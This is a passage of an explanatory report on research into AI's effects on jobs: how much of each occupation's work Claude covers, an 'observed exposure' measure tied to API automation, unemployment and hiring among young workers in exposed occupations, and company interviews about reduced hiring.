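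Anthropic made its success and elasticity calculations partly to answer criticisms about reliability and bottlenecks. It also replies that its estimates describe the models and usage of late 2025, and that better models should succeed more often and take on more tasks. Imas likewise expects retraining, reorganization and better tools to make the gains visible in national data.

### Which parts of a job Claude covers

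Higher productivity can mean that the same people produce more or that fewer people produce the same amount. To study the effect on jobs, Anthropic looked at the share of each occupation's tasks that people used Claude for. Combining its reports up to January, it found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs.

A count of tasks can be misleading, so Anthropic also calculated "effective AI coverage", the share of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully. Data entry workers rank near the top even though people use Claude for only two of their nine tasks, because reading and entering data takes most of their time. Microbiologists rank lower than their task count suggests, since Claude can't do their laboratory work.

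Anthropic also considered what would remain if workers stopped doing the covered tasks. It estimated that those tasks require 14.4 years of education on average, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the economy, so the remaining work would be less skilled overall. Travel agents, for example, would lose itinerary planning and keep ticket printing. Real estate managers' remaining work would be more skilled, however, because they would lose routine record-keeping and keep negotiations.

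Both analyses use Claude.ai data alone. Anthropic suggested that the API data could later show which tasks businesses were building into their operations.

### Why a move to the API might matter for jobs

In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic argued that the shift of coding from Claude.ai to the API "may signal more imminent transformation of work" in the affected jobs. A firm that has built a task into its software can run it many times with little supervision, and may need fewer hours of human work. Anthropic's example is customer service, where automated help with payments and billing is common in the API data.

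*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) builds this idea into a measure called observed exposure. The measure counts tasks that a language model could in theory do at least twice as fast, according to ratings published by Eloundou and colleagues in 2023, and that have enough work-related use in the Claude data from August and November 2025. Fully automated use gets full weight and augmented use gets half. Each occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on them.

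Suppose an office worker spends 30% of her time on invoices, 40% on reports and 30% with clients. If Claude's use is fully automated for invoices and augmented for reports, and augmented use counts half, her job's exposure is 30% + 20% = 50%. If report writing then moves to the API and counts as automated, exposure rises to 70%, even if she still plans and checks every report.

This makes the measure sensitive to problems with the API records. If splitting sessions into single requests makes collaboration look like automation, it also makes occupations look more exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory report that occupations rank in nearly the same order under many alternative choices, including different weights. That supports using the measure to compare jobs, but the percentages are less certain.

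Computer programmers had the highest exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers were at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had no exposure. Computer and mathematical occupations as a group had an observed exposure of 33%, although 94% of their tasks were rated as theoretically possible for language models.

As an outside check, Massenkoff and McCrory compared exposure with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of additional exposure, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower. The theoretical ratings alone had no such relationship, so data on real use seem to add information. But the relationship is slight, and it is with forecast rather than actual growth.

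However, an API call doesn't show that a worker was replaced. Before a firm set up its email sorter, an employee or an older program might have sorted the messages, or they might have gone unsorted. An employee who did the sorting might now answer customers instead. And when the call comes from Claude Code, a developer is often waiting for the result. Researchers could test the argument by checking whether hiring slows more in occupations whose tasks move to the API than in equally exposed occupations whose tasks stay in chat.

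### Employment in the most exposed occupations

Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and among those with no exposure. The gap has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the small increase they found was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence against mass layoffs by early 2026. A doubling of unemployment in the exposed group, from 3% to 6%, would have been easy to see. By the paper's estimate, the method could detect a relative rise of about 1 percentage point, but it could have missed a smaller one.

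The results were less reassuring for workers aged 22 to 25. The rate at which they started jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14% lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, while the rate in unexposed occupations held steady at about 2% a month. Older workers saw no such fall. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected the chart of this result three days after publication because the labels of the two groups were reversed.

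The 14% fall is only just statistically significant, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that young people may have stayed in their existing jobs, found other work or returned to school. But the fall is consistent with earlier research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of workers that age in exposed occupations had fallen by 6% to 16%, mainly because of slower hiring.

None of these results separates the effect of API use from that of chat. The exposure measure combines both, so a slowdown in hiring for exposed jobs would not by itself show that API use had predicted it better than chat use.

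### What companies told Anthropic

Unlike usage logs, interviews can show what a firm did after it automated a task. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported reduced hiring but few layoffs.

According to *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026), the researchers conducted 66 interviews and chose companies for variety, from startups to trucking firms, not to represent the economy. All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, so the study leaves out those that rejected AI or gave up on it. Some managers may also have been reluctant to discuss layoffs with the company that sold them the tool.

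*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies hired more because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

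One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it deployed an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules. This roughly fits Anthropic's argument about the API, since software took over a well-defined task and the company needed fewer people for it. But nobody had to lose a job, so the change might never appear in unemployment figures.

Contractors may have been affected sooner. The Chinese technology publication AppSo (2026) reports in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* that nine companies cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Faisal reports that offshore contractors were particularly affected. A US household survey like the one Massenkoff and McCrory used would miss job losses in other countries.

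The interviews also offer evidence against the objection that automation may not replace any human work. Faisal reports that of about 100 examples of software companies had built with AI, 80% automated tasks people had done by hand and 20% replaced existing software. Even so, the companies rarely responded with layoffs.

Most companies seem to have used the time AI saved to produce more. AppSo reports that of the uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut costs and 7% directly benefited employees. But one executive found that staff didn't want to reveal that AI was saving them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Claude's time estimates would count those ten hours as a productivity gain, even though the company's output would not increase.

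The most valuable uses often involved reorganizing work around AI. Some companies gave one person responsibility for a whole process that several people had shared. Others moved staff to tasks that had become bottlenecks, such as reviewing the much larger amount of code that AI now wrote. This supports the lower productivity estimates for companies that add AI to existing jobs without changing anything else, though companies that reorganize may get closer to the higher estimates.
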